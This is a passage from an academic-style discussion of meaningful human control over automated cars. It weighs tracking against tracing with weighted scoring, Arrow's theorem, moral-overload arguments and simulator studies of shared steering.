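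Suryana, George and other colleagues ran a simulator experiment on how much a driver's behaviour reveals about meaningful human control. Twenty-four people drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a rural road with an automated system that shared the steering with them in one of two ways. They had to overtake slower traffic while facing oncoming vehicles. In every automated drive, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. The researchers recorded steering forces, reaction times and the car's path, and compared them with participants' ratings of control, understanding and responsibility after each drive.

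The researchers predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings but found only one. When the driver and the system pushed against each other more on the wheel, the driver felt less understood by the car. This is evidence about tracking because it concerns whether the car responded to the driver's intentions.

The researchers predicted that drivers who took over more often or moved the car further from its planned path would give higher ratings for responsibility, but they found neither link. A search through other combinations produced three links with responsibility out of 27 tests, when about one or two would be expected by chance. Drivers who reacted faster tended to feel less in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A regulator might therefore be mistaken to treat quick reactions as evidence that drivers feel in control.

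The participants' explanations suggest why behaviour is a poor guide. One knew they were responsible even when not actively controlling the car, while another felt less responsible because the steering wheel could be left to work by itself. On a quiet stretch of road, both might sit with their hands off the wheel, and a sensor could not tell them apart even though they differ on sub-condition (b). Others said they felt more responsible when they distrusted the system and less responsible on a straight, monotonous road.

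The experiment does not prove Suryana's conclusion that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". With 24 participants, most of them students or academics, it could easily have missed a real link, and it did not measure where the drivers were looking. But better sensors would solve only part of the problem, because sub-condition (a) includes knowing what the car would do in situations that have not come up, such as low sun or faded lane markings. A driver's behaviour on an ordinary day shows little of that knowledge.

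A regulator can find out more by questioning drivers. Participants in the workshop that Calvert and Zgonnikov describe thought driving tests still concentrate on handling a traditional car. They proposed assessing drivers repeatedly as the technology changes, possibly with simulators like those airline pilots use. These assessments could include questions about when the car is likely to fail and who would be responsible for a crash. Because manufacturers can change a car's behaviour with a software update, the participants also wanted certification to cover updates, and drivers might then need to relearn the car's limits.

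Drivers can prepare for a knowledge test, just as some Tesla drivers learned how heavily to rest a hand on the wheel. But preparing for a good test teaches them the car's limits, which learning to satisfy a wheel sensor does not. Passing the test would not ensure that a driver stays awake on a motorway, so a regulator who wants a minimum level for tracing needs both the test and the sensors, and should not let a good result on one make up for a poor result on the other.

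## Can the designs be scored and weighed against each other?

Requiring a score of at least 75 on each condition leaves designs A and B, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. To choose between them, someone can score each design on both conditions, decide how much each condition counts, and compare the totals. Engineers call this multi-criteria analysis. It produces a ranking and makes people state their priorities as numbers that others can check.

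### Adding up weighted scores

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Drop the dominated designs. E goes, because C beats it on both conditions.
2. Score each remaining design on each condition.
3. Give each condition a weight. The weights add up to 1, so if tracking has weight *w*, tracing has weight 1 − *w*.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results.
5. Change the weights and scores a little to see whether the winner changes.

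In the notation used earlier, the total for design *d* is:

total(*d*) = *w* × *k(d)* + (1 − *w*) × *c(d)*

The table gives the totals for four values of *w*, with the winner in bold.

| Design | Tracking | Tracing | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.85 | *w* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | **87.5** | 84.5 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| B | 88 | 80 | 84.0 | **85.6** | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| C | 94 | 55 | 74.5 | 82.3 | **88.2** | 92.1 |
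| D | 97 | 20 | 58.5 | 73.9 | 85.5 | **93.2** |

The highest-scoring design changes at three values of *w*. Moving from A to B gains 8 points of tracking and loses 15 of tracing, so B scores higher than A when 8*w* is greater than 15(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 15/23 (about 0.65). By the same calculation, C overtakes B at about 0.81 and D overtakes C at about 0.92.

A regulator who thinks that *w* is roughly 0.7 therefore doesn't need to be precise about it, since B scores highest for any *w* between 0.65 and 0.81. She needs to be more careful about the scores. At 0.7, B leads A by only 1.1 points, so lowering B's tracking score by 2 points would put A ahead. Errors of that size are likely, since the scores are often predictions about designs that nobody has built yet.

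The regulator can also use the calculation to infer a manufacturer's weights from the design it chooses. If a manufacturer builds C and says that it considered only tracking and tracing, its weight on tracking must lie between 0.81 and 0.92. This means it values one point of tracking as much as about 4 to 12 points of tracing, and the regulator can ask it to defend that judgment.

### How the scale changes the winner

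With equal weights, A has the highest raw total. These weights aren't neutral, though, because the tracing scores run from 20 to 95 and the tracking scores only from 80 to 97, so differences in tracing affect the total much more. An analyst might correct for this by rescaling each column so that the worst design gets 0 and the best gets 1. B's tracking score then becomes (88 − 80)/(97 − 80), or 0.47, and its tracing score becomes (80 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 0.80.

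| Design | Equal weights, raw scores | Equal weights, rescaled | Rescaled again without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **87.5** | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 84.0 | 0.635 | **0.598** |
| C | 74.5 | **0.645** | 0.500 |
| D | 58.5 | 0.500 | |

Rescaling makes C the winner. If the manufacturer then withdraws D, which nobody had chosen, and the analyst rescales the columns again, B wins, even though B and C haven't changed and the weights have been equal throughout. Engineers call this a rank reversal.

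Adding D puts C ahead of B because rescaling changes the weights. Dividing tracking by its range of 17 and tracing by its range of 75 makes one original point of tracking count for about 4.4 points of tracing, which is equivalent to setting *w* at 0.815 on the raw scores. That is just past the point where C overtakes B. Without D, the ranges are 14 and 40, equivalent to setting *w* at 0.74, which is well below that point, so B wins. A manufacturer that preferred C to B could exploit this by entering a design like D that it never meant to build.

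*Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) gives another example, in which three designs are scored on yield, safety, controllability and revenue, all equally weighted. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first design scores 4, 5, 4 and 1, a total of 14, and beats the second, which scores 5, 1, 5 and 2, a total of 13. If the team instead gives 3 points to the best design on each criterion, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst, the second design wins by 9 to 8. The new scale shrinks the first design's lead on safety from 4 points to 2, while the second design still leads by one point on each of the other three criteria.

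Jacobs and colleagues point out that rescaling only moves the problem of comparing criteria to an earlier step. A better remedy is to fix the scales before anyone knows which designs will be compared. For example, 0 for tracing could mean that nobody in the chain understands the system or knows that they are answerable, and 100 could mean that somebody fully meets both sub-conditions. The regulator should also state the weights as a rate of exchange, such as two points of tracing for one of tracking, because "equal weights" has no clear meaning until the points are defined.

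### Choosing from rankings alone

Since the scores cause this trouble, we might rank the designs instead. It is much easier to be confident that C tracks better than B than to be confident that the difference is exactly 6 points.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 how little rankings can settle. He asked whether any rule could turn the rankings of individual voters into a ranking for the whole group while meeting a few modest conditions, and proved that none could if there were three or more options. In 2005 Maarten Franssen argued that engineers face the same problem when they compare designs, with criteria in place of voters. Jacobs and colleagues restate Arrow's conditions for this case:

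- The rule works whatever the rankings are, and always gives a complete and consistent overall ranking.
- If one design is better than another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher.
- The overall ranking of two designs depends only on how those two perform, and not on any other design.
- No single criterion decides everything.

Each condition seems reasonable, but no general rule meets all four. According to Gaertner's *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2018), Franssen still thought engineers could learn from the methods that voting theorists had already studied, such as majority rule.

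These methods give little help with tracking and tracing, which rank the four undominated cars in opposite orders. If tracking and tracing get one vote each, every pair of cars ties. Franssen noted that criteria, unlike voters, are rarely equally important, and Gaertner suggests counting an important criterion more than once. But if tracing gets two votes, it wins every comparison two to one, and we choose A however much better the others track. Tracing alone then determines the ranking, which the last condition rules out.

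In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999), Scott and Antonsson argued against applying the theorem to engineering, where they thought it was only indirectly relevant. In their view, nearly all engineering criteria take one of three forms: more is better, less is better, or closer to a target is better. Such criteria usually produce rankings with a single peak, where preference falls on either side of a favourite, and majority rule works well for these rankings.

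Gaertner replies with a counterexample that ranks three designs, of low, medium and high power, on three ordinary criteria. From best to worst, the order is low, medium, high on weight; medium, high, low on power for weight; and high, low, medium on cost. Low beats medium on two of the three criteria, medium beats high on two, and high beats low on two, so majority rule produces a cycle. Tracking and tracing do have the form that Scott and Antonsson describe, and with only two criteria there is no cycle. However, majority rule still gives a tie between every pair of cars, so Scott and Antonsson's reply answers the theorem but does not help anyone choose a car.

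Other engineers accept the theorem but give up one of its conditions. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, defend charts in which designers compare options two at a time. These charts give the same result as the Borda count, a voting method in which an option gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The method breaks the condition that the ranking of two designs should not depend on other designs. Dym and colleagues accept that this is devastating in theory but doubt that it matters as much in practice. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Engineering Design* also argues that breaking the condition does not automatically make a method irrational.

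Without E, the four invented cars tie at 3 points each in a Borda count. With E included, C gets 5 points, A, B and D get 4 each, and E gets 3. C wins because it beats E on both conditions, while the others beat E on only one. A defender could say that this is real information about C. But E is just C with a worse display, and a manufacturer could add a second car like it to widen C's lead. Dropping dominated designs before scoring prevents this, and it also restores the four-way tie.

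So we cannot choose among the cars from rankings alone, and we need to know how much better one is than another. But Jacobs and colleagues review proofs that the impossibility remains even when we can measure the gaps on each criterion, as a thermometer measures gaps in temperature. It disappears only if we can also compare the criteria, and so say how many points of tracing are worth a point of tracking. They think all the criteria in a real design would very rarely be comparable in this way. Often a comparison holds only within a limited range. For example, a designer may accept a slightly weaker product that is cheaper to make, but no saving makes up for a product so weak that it fails.

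### When high tracking hides missing tracing

The main objection to adding scores concerns this limited range. Suppose *w*, the weight on tracking, is 0.8. A car with 100 for tracking and 0 for tracing would total 80, which beats a car with 79 on both. But nobody could fairly answer for the first car, so a method that ranks it higher contradicts the claim that both conditions are necessary.

Lowering *w* reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even with equal weights, the car that scores 100 on tracking and 0 on tracing would tie with a car that scores 50 on both. As long as tracking has any weight, a high tracking score can make up for a complete absence of tracing if the competing design scores low enough.

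Adding scores can also make a balanced design impossible to choose. Slides on value conflicts from KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, compare three options for an AI system that has to protect privacy and explain its decisions. The first option scores 5 for privacy and 1 for explainability, the second 3 and 3, and the third 2 and 5. With a weight of 3 for privacy and 2 for explainability, the totals are 17, 15 and 16. The second option comes last, and no choice of weights would make it win, because it beats the first only if privacy has less than half the total weight and beats the third only if privacy has more than two thirds. Yet neither of the others matches or beats it on both values, and it is the only option without a low score on either value.

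There are other ways to combine scores. *On the use of utility theory in engineering design*, a review, finds that designers almost always add or multiply scores when they model preferences, although the theory requires neither. The table applies three other methods to the invented cars.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two scores | 80 | 80 | 55 | 20 | A and B tie |
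| Product of the two scores | 7,600 | 7,040 | 5,170 | 1,940 | A |
| Floors of 75, then weights with *w* = 0.7 | 84.5 | 85.6 | Rejected | Rejected | B |

Taking the lower score best fits the idea of two necessary conditions, because no amount of tracking can make up for missing tracing. We used the same rule earlier to combine a person's understanding of the system with their understanding that they are answerable. But the rule ignores the higher score. If B's tracking rose from 88 to 100, its result would still be 80, although the car would prevent more crashes. The rule also assumes that 80 for tracking is as good as 80 for tracing. If the tracing test were one point harsher, A would win, and if the tracking test were one point harsher, B would win.

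Multiplying the scores gives 0 to any design that completely lacks either condition. Another advantage is that doubling every score in one column doubles every product, so the winner stays the same. But a high score on one condition can still partly make up for a low score on the other. D's product of 1,940 is slightly higher than the 1,936 of a car with 44 on both. The result also depends on where each scale starts. If we decided that a tracking score of 60 was no better than nothing and subtracted 60 from every tracking score, the products would be 1,900 for A, 2,240 for B, 1,870 for C and 740 for D, and B would win instead of A.

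Applying floors first and weights afterwards seems the best of the three, because it allows trade-offs only among designs that already have enough of both. It also makes the weights easier to set. Once the floors rule out C and D, the regulator needs only a weight that is sensible for choosing between A and B, not one that is sensible for every possible car. The method still has the problems of floors, including the rejection of a design that misses by a single point.

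### Scoring a car's path past a cyclist

Suryana built a scoring method for meaningful human control and tested it in simulation. In the simulation, an automated car approaches a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with one lane in each direction, where overtaking is illegal. Three parties each have one reason. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants the car to keep its distance and not follow closely for long.

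The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. At each moment along each of these four paths, a formula scores from 0 to 1 how well the car is serving each party's reason. The method averages each party's scores over the whole path, multiplies the average by the party's weight, and adds the results. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest.

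The small-gap path is a surprising winner, since Suryana describes it as showing limited regard for the cyclist and the policymaker. Averaging over time may partly explain this. Suppose a path lasts 20 seconds, and the cyclist's mark is 0.2 for the two seconds when the car squeezes past and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.92 because the calm seconds make up for the dangerous ones, much as high tracking can make up for missing tracing in a weighted total. Using the cyclist's lowest mark instead would give 0.2. Suryana notes that designers could combine the moments in other ways, and presents the result as a way to expose the tension between law, speed and safety, not as an endorsement of illegal overtaking.

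The method also has a balance factor, meant to stop designers from neglecting anyone:

final score = balance factor × weighted total

The factor is 1 when all three parties have equal weight. It falls as the weights become more unequal and reaches 0 if any party has no weight, so a designer who leaves the cyclist out gets a score of 0 for every path. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number. As long as it is above 0, it cannot change which path scores highest. To protect the cyclist from a bad path, the factor would have to depend on how each path treats the cyclist, for example by falling when any party's score is very low.

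Suryana also uses a kind of floor, where the car looks for a new path only when a score falls below 0.7. In a related simulation, a car without this check followed the cyclist the whole way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the check, the car began to replan after 11.5 seconds, when the driver's score had fallen too low, and arrived after 18 seconds. It briefly broke the lane rule to do so.

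Small changes in the weights could change which path the car takes. Suryana concludes that designers need to set the weights carefully, but does not say how. The method also scores only tracking. A path could get full marks from all three parties even if nobody understood the car well enough to answer for it. These scores could therefore be used to compare tracking with tracing, but could not settle the comparison on their own.

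### Weights that no argument settles

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that our reasons often fail to show that one option is better than another, or even that the two are equally good. This can happen even when we know all the facts, which gives us reason to doubt that more research or a better moral theory would eventually tell us the right weights.

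His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. If neither is better for you, it doesn't follow that they are equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But most people torn between the two would still be torn after such a small change.

Kozlovski connects this to incommensurability, which means that two things have no common unit of measurement. We can compare the volumes of two cylinders in litres, but there is no unit of justice for comparing two immigration policies. Even without a unit, we can still see that a policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas. Comparison becomes difficult when each option is better in some important way.

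His argument is aimed at Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's idea of ordering reasons by how proximal or distal they are. He says that designers who turned that order into exact values would have to "manufacture a unit of measurement" that may not exist. He imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to a mutiny by assigning a number to the soldiers' unpaid wages, the need for discipline and everything else that matters, then calculating the best response. He finds this absurd, because several responses would be reasonable and no calculation could show that one of them was best.

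Kozlovski discusses reasons within tracking and the explanations that people need for tracing, but his argument also applies to weighing the two conditions against each other. A weighted total implies that at some exact value of *w*, about 0.652 for A and B, the two cars are equally good, and that the slightest improvement to either would make it the better one. A regulator who hesitates between A and B would probably still hesitate if B's tracking score rose from 88 to 88.1, because her reasons are less precise than the formula.

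Tracking and tracing can be partly compared in a common unit, because both help to prevent harm. We could estimate how many crashes B's better tracking would prevent and how many its weaker tracing would cause, and choose the car with fewer crashes. This is worth doing and may settle some cases. But tracing is also meant to ensure that someone can fairly answer for the crashes that still happen, and a count of crashes does not measure that.

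Even if no argument fixes the weights, the regulator can still narrow the choice. Suppose she decides that any *w* from 0.5 to 0.75 is reasonable. A or B wins throughout that range, so she can reject C and D without settling on a single weight. She could then choose between A and B using either of two approaches that Kozlovski describes. She could treat the question as vague and pick one reasonable way of making it precise, such as *w* = 0.7. Or she could follow the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. For example, someone who commits to the clarinet becomes a person for whom music matters more.

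Chang's approach fits a person choosing their own career better than a regulator choosing for other people, because cyclists will bear some of the risk without having committed to anything. The regulator can at least let cyclists take part in the decision, and she can publish the weight she chose. She should also record which other weights she thought reasonable. Kozlovski makes a similar point about a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to one of two patients when the reasons overall favour neither. The doctor cannot justify the recommendation by citing a fact in that patient's favour, because other facts favour the other patient. She needs to know what trade-off the designers built in. Likewise, if an engineer has to explain why a car has less tracing than it could have had, he needs to know that somebody chose the weight, and why.

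## Can a different design remove the conflict?

The regulator has to weigh tracking against tracing only because no available car scores high enough on both. If an engineer built one that did, the regulator could avoid most of the argument about how much weight to give each. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2011) argue in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* that engineers have a duty to look for such designs.

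### From a dilemma to a duty

Their argument starts with moral dilemmas. TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, a page from an online course, defines a dilemma by three statements:

- The agent ought to do A.
- The agent ought to do B.
- The agent cannot do both A and B.

Someone with more obligations than she can meet suffers from moral overload. A designer is in this position if she believes that a car must reach 90 for tracking and 75 for tracing but can build only designs A to E. A lack of money can also cause moral overload. In *What Do We Have to Lose*, Jaap believes he ought to join a protest against an unjust policy in the United States, but he cannot afford the flight home.

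Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel then reason roughly as follows:

1. Choosing the option that is best overall does not cancel the obligation it leaves unmet. What remains is a moral residue.
2. Someone who faces a residue whatever she chooses has reason to get out of that position. She has a second-order duty, a duty about her other duties, to make it possible to do everything she ought to do.
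3. What she can do depends on the options available, and new technology can add options.
4. So engineers, whose work adds options, should look for technology that lets people meet both obligations. This is an important part of an engineer's responsibility.

Suppose a mother promises to attend two school plays, then finds they are on the same evening. She goes to her younger child's play, which is probably the right choice. She still owes the older child an apology, and next year she should ask the schools to choose different dates.

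A critic could reject step 1, since many philosophers hold that people are obligated to do only what they can do. On this view, the mother had only one obligation that evening, to attend the more important play, and she met it. But this makes it hard to explain why she owes an apology. Someone who still rejects the idea of a residue can accept the conclusion on simpler grounds, because a car that does well on both conditions is better than one that does well on only one.

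The duty only requires engineers to try, and they may fail. The prospect of a better design also doesn't permit a manufacturer to sell design D in the meantime. The manufacturer isn't necessarily in a dilemma, since it could sell none of the five cars. That would breach an obligation only if the cars would do so much good, for example by saving lives, that it would be wrong to withhold them.

Sometimes people bring a dilemma on themselves. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* attributes many moral conflicts to recent bad decisions, such as governments cutting healthcare budgets before the virus arrived. Similarly, a manufacturer that spent ten years perfecting hands-off driving without studying what drivers understood about it can't use the resulting dilemma as an excuse.

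### A dam with gates

A Dutch sea barrier shows how engineers can meet two obligations that seemed incompatible. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government began the Delta Works, a series of dams and barriers. It planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal inlet in the south-west, with a solid dam. The dam would have protected the people behind it, but it would also have cut off the tide and destroyed the inlet's saltwater wildlife and its mussel and oyster beds.

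After public protests, with part of the dam already built, the government changed the plan. Engineers fitted the remaining four kilometres with steel gates, which stay open in normal weather and close when a dangerous storm is coming.

This worked because the two obligations apply at different times. The barrier has to close during storms to protect people, but it can stay open for the wildlife the rest of the time. A solid dam met a stricter requirement than was needed for safety. The engineers could see this only by asking what the dam was for, as a designer does when reading a value hierarchy from the bottom up.

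An engineer could similarly ask when a driver has to pay attention. If the driver is needed only at certain moments, the car could drive itself the rest of the time, much as the gates stay open when there is no storm. But forecasters can see a storm coming hours ahead, which gives the operators time to close the gates. A car can fail without alerting its driver, so a design that calls on the driver only when necessary will miss some of the moments when the driver is needed most.

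### What design F would change

Suppose engineers find a car that scores 92 for tracking and 85 for tracing. Like the other designs, F is invented.

| Design (invented) | Tracking | Tracing | Dominated? | Reaches floors of 90 and 75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Warnings only | 80 | 95 | No | No |
| B. Hands-on automation | 88 | 80 | Yes, by F | No |
| C. Hands-off automation | 94 | 55 | No | No |
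| D. Unsupervised automation | 97 | 20 | No | No |
| E. Hands-off, poor display | 90 | 50 | Yes, by C and F | No |
| F. New design | 92 | 85 | No | Yes |

F removes the conflict at these floors because it is buildable and reaches both. Some tension remains, since A is still better on tracing and C and D are still better on tracking, so someone who cares enough about one condition could still prefer another car.

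But far fewer people would. If we add weighted scores as in the previous section, F has the highest total when *w*, the weight on tracking, is between about 0.45 and 0.93. Without F, design B won only between 0.65 and 0.81. Two people who disagreed strongly about the weights might therefore agree on F. With F included, C does not win at any weight, although no single design dominates it. C beats F only when *w* is above 0.94, and at those weights D beats both.

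However, F exceeds the tracking floor by only 2 points. Given the 3-point measurement error assumed earlier, a regulator would want a measured score of about 95 before accepting that a car had reached 90. F would usually score below 95, so a manufacturer could build a car that removed the conflict and still be unable to prove it.

### Steering together

Engineers might get closer to F by letting the driver and the car steer at the same time. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel, so the driver can feel which way the car is steering and push against it without switching anything off. In traded control, the driver and the car take turns steering.

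In the Delft simulator experiment that found few links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, George and colleagues also compared these two ways of steering. Each of the 24 drivers did one drive by hand and then eight automated drives in random order, four in each mode. Each drive covered 1.4 kilometres in just under two minutes, with nine slower vehicles to overtake and five oncoming ones to avoid. In the automated drives, the silent failure also sent the car towards a motorcyclist.

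In the traded mode, drivers took full control by turning the wheel with a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres, roughly what a small apple hanging from the side of the rim would exert. Once the torque had stayed below this for more than a second, the automation gradually regained control.

George and colleagues report the differences in behaviour in standard deviations, which compare each difference with the usual variation between drives.

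| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | 1.33 standard deviations |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | More | 1.37 |
| Strongest force the driver used | Lower | 0.57 |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the planned path | No clear difference | |
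| Feeling of sufficient control | Higher | Exploratory |
| Feeling of understanding the car and working with it | Higher | Exploratory |
| Feeling understood by the car | No clear difference | Exploratory |
| Feeling responsible | No clear difference, and fairly high in both | Exploratory |

Time to collision is how long the car and the motorcyclist would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. It relates most directly to tracking, because it shows how much safety margin the driver and the car together left the motorcyclist. Reaction times and understanding relate to sub-condition (a) and to whether the driver can act in time, and felt responsibility relates to (b). In this experiment, shared steering seems to have improved tracking and (a) without weakening (b), so it looks like a step from a design such as B towards F.

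The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers timed reactions differently in the two modes. With shared steering, a reaction began when the driver's force opposed the car's, while with traded control it depended on the change in authority. They also counted a takeover in the shared mode each time the driver began to oppose the car. This mode encourages frequent small corrections, so a driver can record many takeovers without being more alert.

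Time to collision doesn't have this problem, because the researchers calculated it the same way for both modes. But it showed the smallest of the four differences in behaviour, with a *p*-value of 0.03. That is weak evidence in a study with eight comparisons, since each one adds to the chance of a false positive. The comparisons of feelings were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests.

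The bigger problem is that every automated drive contained a failure. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions, and each participant spent only about 14 minutes on the main drives. Nobody had time to become bored or learn to trust the car, so the experiment can't show whether shared steering prevents the loss of vigilance, as it is supposed to.

Drivers felt equally responsible in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel it. Hazard may also have contributed, since the road was hazardous almost throughout and Suryana argues that perceived hazard keeps operators feeling responsible. Shared steering could weaken the feeling, however, as one participant felt less responsible when it seemed to force certain moves.

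George and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. People may take more risks in a simulator than on a road. The drivers had no pedals, and all were between 23 and 36 years old. The study considered only the driver and measured complicated ideas with one or a few questions each. Feeling in control also does not show that someone is in control. Neither mode was state of the art, since the car never adjusted its path to the driver and gave no audible alerts. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, not as general findings about shared steering.

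George and colleagues also point out that the driver was always better than the automation, which was driving towards a motorcyclist. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggests that sharing control is most likely to help when the human is better than the automation. But in an emergency stop, or when a vehicle is in the driver's blind spot, the car may be right and the driver wrong. A wheel that yields easily to the driver would then make the system respond worse. George and colleagues leave such cases to future research.

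Drivers' sense of being understood is also a poor guide to whether a car tracks their reasons. Drivers felt better understood when the car's steering conflicted less with theirs, but the car was following a prerecorded path and could not respond to their intentions. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning might give drivers a sense of mutual understanding even if the car doesn't adapt. Such tuning could make cars more pleasant to drive, but a manufacturer could also use it to make a car seem to track reasons when it doesn't.

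### Changing the road instead of the car

Engineers can also change the car's surroundings instead of the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, suggest a separate lane for vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists.

Suppose encounters with cyclists make up 20 per cent of the situations a car must handle, weighted by seriousness. The car responds correctly in half of these and in 98 per cent of the others, so its tracking level is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 98, or about 88. If a separate lane keeps cyclists away, the level rises to 98 without any change to the software.

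A separate lane could also help tracing, because engineers and drivers would have less to understand. Each yes-or-no fact that the lane makes irrelevant halves the number of possible combinations, so removing five facts about cyclists from a list of 20 cuts the total from more than a million to 32,768. Engineers could test a much larger share of the combinations, and drivers could learn the car's limits more easily.

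Changing the road can therefore raise both scores, whereas adding autonomy usually makes a system harder to understand. Mecacci and colleagues similarly think physical constraints and a well-arranged environment could achieve much of the desired responsiveness without better AI.

The case for a separate lane is based on the definitions, not on measurements, and one simulator finding counts against it. Some participants felt less responsible on quiet, monotonous roads, and a separate lane would be that kind of road. Fewer surprises make the car easier to understand but also give the driver less reason to keep watching it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the driver still has to intervene.

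### Who controls which part of the traffic

Most towns don't have room for separate lanes everywhere, so cars have to share the road with cyclists and pedestrians. Philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids described three strategies for coordinating automated cars with human drivers, and Mecacci and colleagues extend them to everyone else on the road.

**Cars imitate people.** An automated car could drive as people do, even speeding where they usually speed, so that others could predict it more easily. But its designers would then decide which laws to break, an authority voters never gave them. A person who breaks a traffic rule to avoid something worse can explain the decision to a judge, whereas it is doubtful that a machine could.

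**People adapt to cars.** Governments could require speed limiters in ordinary cars, or wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is about to do something risky. Traffic would become more predictable, but people would lose freedom and privacy, and pedestrians would bear part of the burden of a technology they did not choose.

One design would let cars drive themselves except in difficult situations, which they would hand to the driver. But the driver may not be able to take over in time, and the manufacturer could use its contract to blame her when she fails. The design also defeats much of the purpose of an automated car.

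Mecacci and colleagues describe this as a case of moral overload. In their view, the strategies have these drawbacks because moral control is missing or in the wrong hands. Imitation shifts control from legislators to designers. Adapting people to cars takes control away from people on the road. Handing over the hard cases gives the driver direct control of the steering and brakes, but that may not be the kind of control that makes someone responsible. They propose asking who should control which part of the traffic system. A road authority or an engineer can control a car without touching it if the car responds to their reasons and they understand it and accept responsibility for it. On this view, society doesn't have to choose between automation and control.

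They illustrate this with a zebra crossing. They rank four groups from lowest to highest: pedestrians and other vulnerable people, drivers and passengers, vehicle designers, and the road authority. The system follows the reasons of the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of the groups above it. This check ignores any group whose own reasons conflict with those of groups higher up. The rule extends to several people one that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had proposed for a single driver's proximal and distal reasons.

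| At the crossing | Whose reasons the car follows | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses lawfully | The pedestrian's | It stops |
| A pedestrian crosses lawfully, but the driver wants to keep going | The pedestrian's | It stops and refuses the driver's command |
| A pedestrian stands in the road to hold up traffic | The driver's | It lets the driver honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian |
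| A pedestrian holds up traffic, and the driver tries to push through | The designer's | It falls back on its programmed behaviour |

Mecacci and colleagues don't discuss the case in the bottom row, but the outcome follows from their rule. The car never hits the pedestrian who is holding up traffic, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies.

Mecacci and colleagues use this scenario to argue that the trade-off can be smaller, but they do not show that it is. They call the scenario necessarily sketchy, give no measurements, and do not compare a crossing run by their rule with one run by any of the three strategies. They also accept that the system would have to recognise when people, such as the pedestrian holding up traffic, stop responding to the reasons of others. They leave open how far this is technically possible.

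The argument is also weakest where people disagree. Mecacci and colleagues say that giving control to pedestrians takes none from anyone else as long as their interests and values are aligned, but when they are aligned, there is little to trade off. When the driver wants to keep going and the pedestrian wants to cross, the rule takes control from the driver. That is surely the right decision, but it requires deciding whose reasons count most. Most of the scenario concerns this conflict within tracking and would not change drivers' understanding of their cars.

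Mecacci and colleagues discuss tracing much more briefly, and the original conflict returns there. They say designers must ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the ability, knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. A six-year-old at the crossing would not know that she is partly in control of a traffic system, and nobody should hold her responsible for it. If designers apply the requirement strictly, the car must not respond to her reasons, but if they relax it, she becomes a controller who can't be held responsible.

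Mecacci and colleagues could reply that the car would stop anyway, because the road authority wants children to be safe. This protects the child, but the car is then tracking the authority's reasons instead of hers. The more people a system responds to directly, the more of them will be unable to meet the tracing condition.

### Has the conflict gone or only moved?

These examples suggest a general objection, which is that a new design may appear to remove a conflict only because nobody is measuring what it makes worse.

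A different design can put new burdens on the operator and other road users. A driver who shares the steering has to keep her hands on the wheel and correct the car for the whole journey. One participant in the simulator said that the need for continuous vigilance reduced the feeling of control. People buy automated cars largely to avoid this work, so shared steering responds less well to that reason than hands-off driving does. Mecacci and colleagues also expect that pedestrians and cyclists would need education about automated traffic, and they treat this as a trade-off for sharing control more widely.

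A new design can also harm another value. The Eastern Scheldt barrier cost far more than a solid dam, and it did not fully preserve the saltwater inlet. Its piers and gates narrow the inlet, so the tide flows more weakly and returns less sand to the tidal flats. As a result, the flats where wading birds feed are slowly eroding.

Finally, a design can score well because it handles fewer situations. Suppose a car scores 98 for tracking in separate lanes, but the lanes cover only 30 of every 100 kilometres that its owner drives. On the other 70 she drives as design A allows, which scores 80. If every kilometre counts equally, the tracking score for all her driving is 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80, or about 85. That is 5 points better than design A, not the 18 that the manufacturer might advertise. A smaller operating domain can still be a good idea, since using design A everywhere would be worse, but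 the conflict remains for most of her driving.

Someone could push the objection further and say that engineers never remove a conflict, since every new design costs something. This goes too far, because a design that reaches both floors ends the conflict between the two conditions even if it costs more. The cost matters in a different way if it pushes some other value below its own minimum. Then the designer has exchanged one conflict for another. We can check for this in four steps:

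1. Choose the journeys before comparing the designs, and include those that the new design can't make.
2. Measure tracking and tracing after people have used the design for long enough to get used to it.
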